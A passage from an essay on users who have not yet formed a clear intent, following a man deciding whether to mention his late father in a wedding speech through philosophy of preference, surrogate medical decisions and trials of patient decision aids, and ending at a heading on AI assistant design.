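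Two of the researchers then read 135 conversations and labeled each prompt with the intention that fit it best. Only 38.5% of the conversations matched the student's stated intention throughout, and about a quarter departed from it in the first prompt. Wittig and colleagues think early-career developers may struggle to decide in advance exactly what they want from the model.

Some of these students were probably undecided, but the mismatches are weak evidence of it. A student who asks for code, receives it and then asks how it works has got what they wanted and moved on. Wittig and colleagues offer a similar explanation, since questions about the programming language were the most common mismatch. They had told students to open a new conversation when their intention changed, but the chatbot would then have lost all its context on the problem, so students had a good reason to continue in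 the same conversation.

A first prompt that does not match its label could reflect a careless click or a disagreement about labels, but not a change of direction during the conversation. A question about an error message, for example, might count as fixing a bug or as asking about the language. The mismatch occurred in 37% of the 52 conversations about generating code, but in only 11% of the 37 about fixing bugs. People may know better what they want when something is broken, or "fixing a bug" may just be an easier label to apply.

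The labels also describe the kind of help a student wanted, not the result they wanted. A student who is certain they want code for a login page but has no idea how the page should behave would look consistent in this study. Another student might know every detail of the page and still pick the wrong label at the start.

The participants were also novices using a model from several generations ago, so the percentages may not apply to experienced developers working with current agents. Wittig and colleagues could easily improve the method by adding "not sure yet" to the list of intentions and asking again after the chatbot's first reply. If students who chose "not sure yet" changed direction more often than the rest, their changes would be much better evidence that they had started without a goal.

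## Whether a choice not yet made counts as a hidden preference

Suppose Ben thinks about his speech for a week. He rereads his father's letters, talks to his sister and decides to include his father in the speech. If Ben was always going to decide this after careful thought, a critic could say that the speech about his father was his target from the start and he just hadn't worked it out yet, as 17 × 23 equals 391 before anyone does the multiplication. The assistant would then have to infer what Ben wants, as it does with Ana, but this would be harder.

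### What a better-informed Ben would want

Philosophers have developed this idea in theories of what is good for a person. What people want is a poor guide to this, because they can want things by mistake. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Defining a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant avoids such mistakes, but it overlooks their need for information. A filmgoer who doesn't know when a film starts needs to look up the time, but would not want to if they already knew it.

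Several philosophers therefore ask what an informed version of the person would advise the actual person to want. In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about his situation and reasoned without mistakes. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gave a similar account of what people have reason to do, and expected fully rational people to give the same advice. Connie Rosati named such views *ideal-adviser* theories.

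*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a related aim for a superintelligent AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal is that the AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be.

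The critic is clearly right about some cases that look like absent intent. Suppose Ben hasn't decided whether to mention their father in the speech only because he doesn't know how his sister would take it, and she has told a cousin that she hopes he will. Ben cares more about pleasing her than about anything else in the speech, so he would mention their father as soon as he heard this. His values and one fact already determine the answer, and an assistant that knew both could infer it.

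### Several fair routes to a decision

Unlike multiplication done correctly, reflection may give different answers depending on how you do it. If Ben reads the letters first, he may ring his sister with several stories and ask her which one to tell. If he rings her first, they may talk about the party, and he may settle on a light speech and keep the letters to himself. Either way, he has the same information by the end of the week and has made no mistake.

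Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the appeal to fully informed preferences is unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed versions of them, who may give conflicting advice. He also held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. Even if an adviser lived each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, once all the memories came back they would see each life very differently from how they saw it while living it. Rosati (1995) also questioned whether any single viewpoint could take in all the lives open to a person. Ben's wedding speech matters less than a life, but he faces a similar problem, because he cannot undo an evening with his father's letters before he rings his sister.

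In reply to the first objection, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament. A computer would simulate versions of the person who had developed in different ways, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. The post also points out that a theory defining a person's good has to give an answer in every case, whereas a method for estimating it can be useful without being perfect. A parliament would give Ben's assistant something to act on. But if 55 of 100 simulated Bens voted to mention his father, a slightly different choice of members could reverse the result, so it would be odd to say Ben had wanted that result all along.

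gwern's *Against utilitarianism* replies that Sobel's argument depends on an adviser who never errs, which no ethical theory could supply. A commenter on the post, torekp, adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. This is a reasonable defence of ideal-adviser theories, but it concedes that they sometimes have no answer to give.

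If 97 out of 100 fair routes led Ben to mention his father, calling this a hidden preference would do little harm. It would be misleading if only 55 did, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between the two.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*, and his proposal, the best-known one for acting on what people would want after reflection, allows for cases like Ben's. The AI should act only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and where humanity's course depends on choices people have not made, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the limit by suggesting that nearly all humans might object to an AI turning them into paperclips but might never agree on pizza toppings.

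Yudkowsky also thinks it should take less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about. The 100 Bens might split evenly over whether to mention his father, but nearly all of them would refuse to describe his father's last days in hospital to the wedding guests. An assistant can infer that Ben would refuse this, even though it can't tell which speech he wants.

The critic might answer that only the best route counts, and that it leads to one speech. That requires a way to decide which route is best. Ben's present views can't decide it if, as is probable, he has no view on whether to read letters before making phone calls. Using the views he would have after reflecting well would make the definition circular.

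A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who raises another difficulty. People keep a watch's batteries charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if Ben's considered choice makes a speech right for him, it is not obvious why he has to be careful and well informed in choosing. Defenders of ideal advisers can reply that a well-informed Ben is reacting to the real speech, while an ignorant Ben is reacting to a false idea of it. That is a good reason to correct Ben's mistakes, but it does not help to choose between two versions of him who have made none.

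### Being disposed to choose something

Even if every fair route would lead Ben to mention his father, it doesn't follow that he has decided to. Someone who would accept a marriage proposal isn't engaged until somebody proposes and they say yes. Deciding, unlike being disposed to decide, lets Ben ask his mother for photographs, warn his aunt, and stop going over the question at night.

The critic can fairly reply that much of what Ana wants is a disposition too. She may never have thought of the words "dry humour", and her taste may show only in the drafts she would reject. But Ana can reject those drafts now, whereas Ben would first have to decide how to weigh two things he cares about against each other. Until he does, he may like a draft in the morning and not in the evening.

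Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He thinks that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they do it badly and are too fond of meddling. He expects that different precautions would suit a powerful AI. But the everyday rule seems about right for an assistant helping with a speech. The assistant may tell Ben what his sister said and let him react, but it should not write the speech he would want after a week's thought and present it as the one he asked for.

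### When neither speech is better

Ben's routes might also diverge because the reasons for the two speeches do not favour either. Ruth Chang, who holds that options can be "on a par", argues in *Hard Choices* that this is what makes a choice hard. On her view, the difficulty does not come from ignorance or mean that the options can't be compared. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) describes her case as an argument by elimination. If two options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

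The case for calling the two speeches comparable is the chaining argument in Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*. A dreadful speech about Ben's father is plainly worse than a good speech that leaves him out, so those two can be compared. If we improve the dreadful speech one line at a time until it is excellent, no single line seems able to make it incomparable with the good one, so the excellent speech and the good one must be comparable too.

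Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so repeating that step can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. He thinks "comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap". *How It All Relates* also rejects parity and argues that one of the three ordinary relations always holds, although vagueness sometimes leaves it indeterminate which. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, acknowledges that many philosophers explain hard cases by indeterminacy, but she finds this the least plausible explanation.

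Ben's assistant does not need to settle this dispute. Whether the speeches are on a par, incomparable or in a vague borderline region, an adviser who has corrected all of Ben's mistakes cannot tell him that one is better. The critic's case is strongest if one speech is better and Ben doesn't know which. Even then, the hidden fact is about the speeches, and Ben might learn it and still want the worse one.

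Ben could still have a disposition even if his options are on a par. He might reliably choose to mention his father, as a diner might always order the fish although the lamb is on a par with it. But the reasons would not explain the pattern, and he could have chosen otherwise without making a mistake.

Chang thinks people settle such choices by commitment. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she warns that forcing a ranking onto options that are on a par distorts their value, and she compares letting others settle our hard choices to becoming the version of ourselves that our parents want. She thinks committing to an option can give a person a reason for it that they did not have before. If she is right, part of what makes the speech right for Ben does not exist until he commits to it, so no study of him beforehand could have found it.

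In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang allows coin tosses, as far as the options themselves go, when a person is uncertain or the options are incomparable or indeterminate, but never when they are on a par. That last restriction is harder to accept, because if Ben had to speak in five minutes and still could not choose, a toss would be a sensible way to avoid saying nothing.

### Whether more thought would help

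The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between *tentative* and *assertive* incompleteness in a ranking. Incompleteness is tentative if someone has not yet ranked two options but could with more thought or information. It is assertive if the options cannot be ranked, however long anyone thinks.

Some numbers show how the two differ. Say Ben cares about honouring his father and about keeping the mood light, and scores each speech out of ten on both. If *w* is the weight he gives to honouring his father, then

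value of a speech = *w* × (score for honouring his father) + (1 − *w*) × (score for lightness)

Suppose his values commit him to a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, but to nothing more exact:

| Speech | Honours his father | Light | Value at *w* = 0.3 | Value at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With his father | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| The same, with a better closing line | 9 | 4.5 | 5.85 | 7.2 |
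| Without his father | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| A dull one without his father | 2 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Under one rule, a speech is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews several models that work like this. The rule leaves the speech with Ben's father and the good one without him unranked, because the first scores higher above a weight of 0.4 and the second scores higher below it. A better closing line improves the first speech at every weight in the range but still doesn't rank it above the second. This distinguishes Ben from someone indifferent between the two, who would then prefer the improved speech. The dull speech scores lower than all the others at every weight, so Ben can rule it out without deciding anything about his father.

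The same table can describe a person who has decided. If Ana gave her father's memory a weight of exactly 0.5 and the assistant knew only that it lay between 0.3 and 0.6, the gap would be in the assistant's knowledge. Cailloux and Destercke ask whether an incomplete ranking shows "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". The answer affects what the assistant can learn from a choice. If Ben picks the speech with his father and the assistant believes he has a complete strict ranking, it will conclude that he prefers that speech to the other. If his ranking is actually incomplete, the assistant can conclude only that he doesn't prefer the other speech.

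In Sen's terms, a real gap can be tentative or assertive. A week of thought might close a tentative gap by narrowing Ben's range to between 0.5 and 0.6, where the speech with his father always wins. If the gap is assertive, his range will still include weights on both sides of 0.4. The experiments in which people declined to rank some gambles suggest that gaps exist, but they don't show how many would close with more thought.

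A tentative gap supports the critic only if it closes the same way on nearly all the fair routes. One fair route might narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.6, and another to between 0.3 and 0.35. Thinking would close the gap on both routes but give opposite answers, so neither answer existed beforehand.

Ben can still choose sensibly even if the gap is assertive. When there is no best option, Sen recommended picking a *maximal* one, meaning one that no available option beats. His example was Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot rank two haystacks, although either would be better than starving. Ben can reasonably give either of the two good speeches, but it would be a mistake to give the dull one or to stay silent because he couldn't decide.

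An assistant that fixes on one weight will miss all this. At 0.45, the middle of Ben's range, the speech with his father scores 6.25 and the good one without him scores 5.75, but those scores don't show that the order depends on a question Ben has not settled. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents which work by optimising several objectives cannot, because of how they are built, identify incommensurable options.

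### Choosing for patients who cannot choose

When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors in many places ask the family to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*.

In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. People who could still decide for themselves said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

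These studies count the patient's own answer as correct, so they treat every patient like Ana, but some patients may have had no view until the researchers asked. Suppose 30% of the answers came from people with no settled view, who were as likely to say yes as no. Then even a surrogate who knew every settled view would score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. A score of 68% would mean surrogates were right about 76% of the settled views, since (0.68 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.76. The 30% is invented, but any such share would mean some of the surrogates' apparent errors did not come from failing to know the patient.

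In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* to help families. It would use surveys to estimate what a patient wants, based on characteristics such as age and sex. Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's own writing.

Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence about an individual, just as a court should not convict a man of sneaking into a stadium because most of the crowd did. Stephen John had already questioned whether sorting patients into categories respects their autonomy. Supporters of using these statistics can answer that relatives also rely on generalisations, and often on their own wishes. Some of Sharadin's objection doesn't apply to a model trained on the patient's writing, because its evidence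 is at least about the patient. But the model could give just as definite an answer for someone who had never considered the treatment as for someone who had refused it for years.

It is also unclear which version of the patient to ask about. A man who has always dreaded being paralysed might refuse treatment if he could speak on the day of his accident, but be glad to be alive two years later. "What he would have chosen" can refer to either version of him, so whoever decides on his treatment has to reconcile Sobel's conflicting advisers.

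Substituted judgment gives weight to a choice the patient never made, which seems to support the critic, but doctors use it only when the patient cannot choose. If she wakes up, they ask her, and they would do so even if a predictor were right 99% of the time. If she then chose the treatment the predictor had rated unlikely, they would follow her choice and conclude that the predictor had been wrong. The critic can reply that they ask because people value having a say, which is compatible with a hidden preference. That may be so, but then even an excellent prediction lacks the authority of a decision. It substitutes for a decision only when the patient cannot make one, whereas Ben can decide for himself.

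### Wanting to decide well

Another objection is that Ben does want something definite, even though he has no particular speech in mind. He wants to decide well, which may mean knowing how his sister feels, seriously considering both speeches, and choosing without anyone pushing him. An assistant can infer this preference about how to decide and help him satisfy it.

The objection is right, and it restores much of what seemed lost. Help can now fail, for instance if the assistant knows what Ben's sister told their cousin and doesn't mention it. We can also classify failures in the usual way again. Ben misspecified his request when he typed "a short speech for my sister's wedding" but wanted help with a decision. If he had typed "help me decide whether to mention my father" and received a finished speech, the assistant would have misinterpreted him. If that same request sometimes produced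 a useful comparison and sometimes a lecture on grief, the problem would be sampling variance.

But the higher target doesn't determine which speech Ben should give. He could read the letters first and decide to include his father, or ring his sister first and decide not to, and decide well either way. Similarly, election observers can tell whether officials rigged the count, but they can't work out who ought to win from the demand for fairness. So the number in Ben's sum is still missing, and filling it in afterwards with his final choice only brings back the hindsight target.

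The critic could restate the higher target as "the speech I would choose if I thought about it well". That phrase describes a single speech only if all the fair routes lead to the same one, so it adds nothing to the argument about routes.

Not everyone has a settled preference about how to decide, either. Ben might mainly want the speech finished by Friday. Or he might be unsure whether to consult his sister, since asking her would spoil the surprise, and then he has absent intent about how to decide as well as about what to say. Still, people who disagree about what to choose often agree about what would make the process unfair. Whatever Ben would choose, he would almost certainly object if the assistant hid a relevant fact or wore him down until he agreed. The assistant can therefore often be more confident about how he wants to decide than about what he will choose.

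## How people decide what they want, and how others can help

Ben may want to decide well and still not know where to begin, and there is an old doubt about whether reasoning can help him at all. Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, takes curing the patient as the goal and deliberates about how to do it. This describes an assistant working for Ana quite well, since she supplies the end and the assistant looks for the means. But Ben has no definite end to start from on the question of his father.

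### Making a vague end specific

Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, argued against Aristotle that people do deliberate about ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains why several philosophers have agreed with him. People want to succeed in their careers or be loyal to their friends without being clear about what that requires. Until they make these ends more specific, they can't work out the means. Ben wants to do right by his family in a speech of a few minutes, but that end is too vague to write from.

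Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's account of deliberation also covers this kind of thinking. Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about, "toward the end", can mean a tool for reaching a settled end, as a drug is a means of relieving pain, or it can mean a part of the end itself. A story about Ben's father would be "toward the end" in the second sense, because it would be part of what made the speech good. By considering the story, Ben also works out what a good speech for this wedding would be.

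Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this *specification* and distinguishes it from applying a rule and from finding means to an end. Roughly, a narrower end specifies a wider one if anything that meets the narrower end also meets the wider one, and the narrower end adds relevant detail such as how, when or for whom. "Do right by my family by telling one story about Dad" and "do right by my family by keeping the day light and leaving Dad out" both specify Ben's vague end, but he can't deduce either from it. An assistant that inferred his vague end perfectly would still lack the detail, because Ben has to add it.

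He could add it arbitrarily, and Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, examines how a person avoids that. Ben's other ends help, because he also wants to finish without breaking down and wants his sister to be the centre of attention, and these count against many versions of the speech. Sometimes the thinking also changes the original end. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, gives the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more and more attractive as they learn more about the work.

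Richardson also holds that people's most concrete judgments are often among their firmest. Ben is more certain that he won't describe the hospital than he is of any principle about grief and weddings, so a helper who asks him for principles first is probably starting with the harder question.

It is hard to know when to stop deliberating about what you want. Ben, for example, could still be rewriting his speech in the taxi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that reasoning about ends has no straightforward criteria for success, which encourages some people to deny that it is reasoning. Richardson answers that no principle determines when to stop, and that the person deliberating declares the matter closed. Garver points out that this may be unwelcome, since further reasoning can undo whatever was settled. Some people may feel safer with ends they never examine.

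### Settling part of it now

Bratman's account of planning helps explain the taxi example. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people treat their plans as fixed unless they have a good reason to reconsider them, rather than working out the best course of action at every moment.

Such plans can be partial. If Ben decides on Monday to tell a story about his father, he can leave the choice of story until Thursday. The plan already guides his thinking, because he now has to choose a story and can rule out drafts that don't fit. It also makes him easier to help. Before he decided, an assistant could only help him make that decision, but afterwards it can start looking for stories.

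Partial planning also has a risk. Ben may settle the easy points first, such as a six-minute speech with a toast at the end, and then find that they leave no room for the tribute he would have wanted. A helper can reduce this risk by asking which open question affects the others most.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

A person can answer "What do I want?" by looking for evidence about themselves or by making up their mind. Richard Moran draws this distinction in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001).

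He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can assess the strength of his resolution as a psychologist would, and predict from his record that he will soon gamble again. The prediction may be good, but he still has to decide whether to gamble, and he avoids that question if he treats the prediction as the answer. Similarly, Ben might notice that he always changes the subject when his father comes up, and conclude that he will leave him out. He would have learned something about his habits, but he would still have to decide whether to follow them.

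Self-observation is still useful. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker notes that deliberation often begins with the question "What do I want to do?" Baker takes this literally, as a question about which desire is strongest. Ben would be foolish to ignore a strong wish to talk about his father, but he can decide not to for his sister's sake.

This means Ana and Ben have different authority over what they want. Ana's best friend may know that she would hate an earnest speech before Ana has told anyone, and may still be right when Ana, in a hurry, types that earnest is fine. Ben's best friend may correctly predict that he will mention his father, but mentioning him becomes Ben's target only when Ben decides to do it. If he decides not to, the friend's prediction was wrong, and Ben has not misreported anything.

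Ben's authority is narrow. His decision doesn't make the speech wise and has no bearing on whether his sister will be hurt. He can also be wrong about having decided. If he announces that he is leaving his father out and then spends three nights polishing the version that includes him, his friend has good reason to doubt that he has decided. A helper can therefore tell Ben a lot, including facts he lacks and signs that he is still torn. But if the helper tells him "you want your father in the speech," he may take it as a discovery about himself and stop thinking.

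### When there is nothing to decide between

Deliberation doesn't help when someone has no reason to prefer one option to another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser describe a shopper facing identical tins of soup who would rather have any of them than none. A shopper who insisted on a reason for taking one tin over another could not take any. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call taking one *picking*, and reserve *choosing* for cases where the person prefers what they take.

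Cal can pick his whole speech, and Ben can pick on smaller points. If two stories about his father would work equally well and Ben doesn't mind which he tells, he can pick either or let the assistant pick one.

If his reasons still don't favour either speech on the main question, Ben's situation may resemble the soup example, except that he has strong reasons on both sides. He will give whichever speech he settles on for the reasons that support it. A helper who picks for him at this point makes a decision that was Ben's to make.

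### Ben's decision, step by step

Here is one way that Ben could work through it with an assistant.

1. He writes down what is settled. The speech must last less than ten minutes, be fit for his grandmother to hear, and be mostly about his sister.
2. He lists what is open. He writes "mention Dad or not?" and sees that the tone and length depend on the answer. He also writes "thanks first or last?", realises that he doesn't care, and leaves it to the assistant.
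3. He asks for contrasting options. The assistant writes two openings, one built around his father and one that never mentions him, and keeps everything else as similar as it can.
4. He names the reasons that each one brings up. The opening about his father makes him proud, but the groom has disappeared from it and Ben isn't sure he could get to the end. The other one is fun, and he feels as if he is pretending. He reads the first aloud, because whether he can get through it is a question of fact.
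5. He makes a provisional choice. Neither opening is right, so he asks for a third, with one short story about his father teaching his sister to ride a bicycle. He treats that as the speech for a day.
6. He revises. The story ends with his father's death, and when he reads it to a friend the room goes quiet for too long. He cuts the last line, so that the story ends with his sister cycling away.
7. He commits. He tells his mother what he is going to say, and will reopen the question only if something new comes up, such as his sister asking him not to.

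The third opening did more than split the difference. Suppose the speech with the bicycle story scores 7 for honouring his father and 6.5 for lightness. Over the same range of weights as before, it compares with the other two like this:

| Speech | Value at a weight of 0.3 | Value at a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Built around his father | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Without his father | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| One short story about his father | 6.65 | 6.8 |

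The short story beats the speech without Ben's father at every weight in the range, so Ben can settle on mentioning him and only has to decide how much to say. The longer tribute wins if his weight is above about 0.56, which nothing has yet ruled out. An assistant that kept asking which of the two original openings he preferred would never have helped him narrow the decision this way. Some choices, such as whether to accept a job in another country, have no middle option.

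Real deliberation is also less orderly than this list. Ben might realize at the fourth step that he had a firm requirement all along, or become unsure at the seventh and go back to the third. Once he has committed, he has a definite intent on this point, just as Ana does. If the next draft tells four stories about his father, it doesn't match that intent, and it makes sense again to ask whether he worded the request poorly or the model misread it.

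### Putting a price on a lake

Governments sometimes need to put a dollar figure on what a whole population wants. American law makes polluters pay for the damage they do to natural resources, so economists survey people about how much they would pay to prevent or repair it, a method called *contingent valuation*. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people can care a great deal about a lake without having a dollar figure in mind.

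They cite an experiment in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a loss to society. One group was given a loss of $1,000,000 and the other a loss of $10,000. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times its given loss, or $910,000, and the second at 0.89 times, or $8,900. Both groups ranked the causes in much the same order, but the dollar values depended almost entirely on the number the researchers supplied, as they did when business students priced keyboards. In another study, residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to save the fishing in one small area of Ontario as in the entire province.

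Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should work like architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. They illustrate their method with a pollutant in Lake Michigan. An analyst asks experts what has happened to the lake, then asks small groups of affected people, from environmental campaigners to the local chamber of commerce, what matters to them about it. Dead fish might mean an ugly beach, lost genetic diversity or lost fishing jobs. The groups score the possible levels of each kind of damage from 0 to 100 and weight the kinds against each other. The analyst checks their answers for consistency as they go. For example, a group that weights A twice as heavily as B, and B four times as heavily as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.

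The analyst then adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into money, using an item with a known price. Suppose that losing a ton of fish scores 2 units and costs a fishery $5,000. Each unit is then worth $2,500, and damage of 300 units comes to $750,000. If the fish price were twice as high, the damage estimate would double, so Gregory and colleagues recommend checking the conversion against several known prices. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which change the total most, and takes those back to the groups.

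This has advantages over asking for a single figure. People don't need to understand chemistry to judge how much an ugly beach matters. They also don't have to say what they would pay, which many resent when somebody else did the damage. In a study of air quality, 35% of respondents either refused to name a payment or said they would pay nothing, although they rated the improvement highly on other scales.

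The consistency checks don't show that a group held its stated values beforehand, because the group may have become consistent only by adjusting its weights until they multiplied correctly. Gregory and colleagues accept that their method would influence people's values in ways nobody could fully predict. They defend it because it leaves a record that lets others see what people took into account. They also suggest asking groups whether they could accept small changes that would bring their totals closer together, but a keen analyst could use that question to pressure them. In 1992 they knew of nobody who had used the method for this purpose, so their case rested on argument and on the failures of the alternative.

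### Patients whose doctors guess wrong

Medical researchers have tested their methods of helping people decide far more thoroughly, but many of the failures they set out to fix involve patients like Ana.

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes an imagined patient, Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. She dreads surgery but doesn't say so, and accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Later she talks to a friend with breast cancer who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else first. Susan bitterly regrets the operation. The hospital would have launched an inquiry if the laboratory had mixed up her biopsy, but nobody investigates the mistake about what she wanted because nobody knows it happened.

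The gap between what people want and what others think they want can be very wide. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. The remedy in this case is to ask the patients, because they could state their priorities.

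Mulley and colleagues want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", which they define as an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. A doctor would make a first guess from data on the priorities of similar patients, collected from people who are actually ill, and then correct it by talking with the patient.

Some of their evidence fits this idea less well. Once patients with benign prostate disease learned that surgery could cause sexual problems, 40% fewer preferred it. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid lowered the share of heart patients who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. Some of these patients probably already had values that settled the matter once they knew the facts. Others may have been weighing sexual function against relief from symptoms for the first time. For them, "what the patient would choose if fully informed" may have no single answer, just as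 Ben's week of reflection could end in either speech. A doctor who tries to diagnose such a patient's preference may therefore create one instead.

The conversation that Mulley and colleagues recommend suits both kinds of patient better than their definition does. It is a form of *shared decision making* and has three parts:

- In *team talk*, the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable treatment, that the best one depends on what matters to the patient, and that they will work on the decision together.
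- In *option talk*, the doctor goes through the benefits and harms of each treatment, including waiting if that is feasible, and watches how the patient reacts.
- In *decision talk*, the doctor asks whether the patient is ready to decide or to hear a recommendation. If not, they return to the options.

A patient who has already decided can go through this quickly. If her choice seems to conflict with her stated priorities, the doctor points that out and encourages her to think further. If she asks for a recommendation, the doctor first checks what matters most to her, then gives one and asks whether it feels right. The doctor can also say they need to know more about her before recommending anything. Returning to the options gives someone like Ben a chance to reconsider, when in a hurried appointment he might otherwise agree to whatever he heard last.

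### What the trials of decision aids found

Doctors can use a *patient decision aid* for part of this work. This is a leaflet, video or website that explains the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients consider which features matter most to them. This last step is called *values clarification*. A patient might rate how much she minds a long recovery, or weigh a long recovery against a higher chance of needing a second operation. The experiments on preference construction suggest that the comparison would give steadier answers than the rating.

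Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has tracked trials of decision aids since 2003. Its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), pooled results from 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

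| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid (95% confidence interval) | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58 | 12,104 |
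| Feeling unclear about personal values | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55 | 11,880 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regret about the decision | 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 | 3,707 |

If 30 in 100 patients would make an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, the first row implies that about 53 in 100 would with an aid. Aids used during a consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half, and aids used beforehand made no clear difference to its length.

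There is strong evidence that decision aids inform people and involve them more in the decision. The evidence that the aids lead to choices that match patients' values is weaker. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary, expresses only moderate confidence in this effect because so few of the trials reported on it. Researchers also measure informed choice in many ways; *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* brings together 16 systematic reviews on the subject.

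The pooled results also don't show whether the aids help patients find a preference they already had or form a new one. A patient who discovers what she wanted all along and a patient who makes up her mind will both report feeling clearer about their values. The second patient's choice may match her values partly because the aid helped to shape them.

The aids also combine information with values clarification, so it is hard to tell which part has the effect. *Effects of Decision Aids for Menorrhagia* (Kennedy et al., 2002) separated the two in a trial. Women with heavy menstrual bleeding received usual care, usual care plus information about their options, or the information plus an interview to clarify their preferences. The hysterectomy rate was 48% in the first two groups and 38% in the interview group. Information alone didn't change the rate, which suggests that talking through what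 they wanted changed some women's decisions. This is a single trial, and it can't show whether the interviewer drew out a reluctance to have surgery that the women already felt or helped them reach a view.

Better knowledge doesn't always change what people do on average. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which pools earlier reviews, found that decision aids multiplied the odds of good knowledge about cancer risks and screening by 3.36, but had no significant effect on whether people went for screening (odds ratio 0.87, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.13). This doesn't necessarily mean the aids failed, since some people may have decided to go and others not to, and those changes could cancel out in the average.

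More surprisingly, the trials found no clear difference in regret, though patients who use an aid might be expected to regret their choices less if those choices fit them better. Perhaps people come to terms with most treatments however they chose them, much as Ben might be glad of either speech. Stacey and colleagues also call for more research on whether patients stick with the option they chose and on how the aids affect costs. Their search for trials ended in March 2022. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, searched up to November 2025 for trials with cancer patients. They began from the view that the benefits for this group were still unclear and varied with how the aid was delivered.

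The trials are also a limited guide to helping Ben. A decision aid compares existing treatments, and experts have already listed the benefits and harms of each. Ben chose a speech that nobody had listed as an option when he started, and most of his reasons came to him while he was reading drafts.

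## AI assistants designed to help users form an intent

The assistant wrote contrasting openings for Ben's speech because he asked for them. Many people would not think to ask, so some designers build systems that offer this kind of help unprompted. Whether a system does so depends largely on what its designers assume about the user.

### What designers assume about the user

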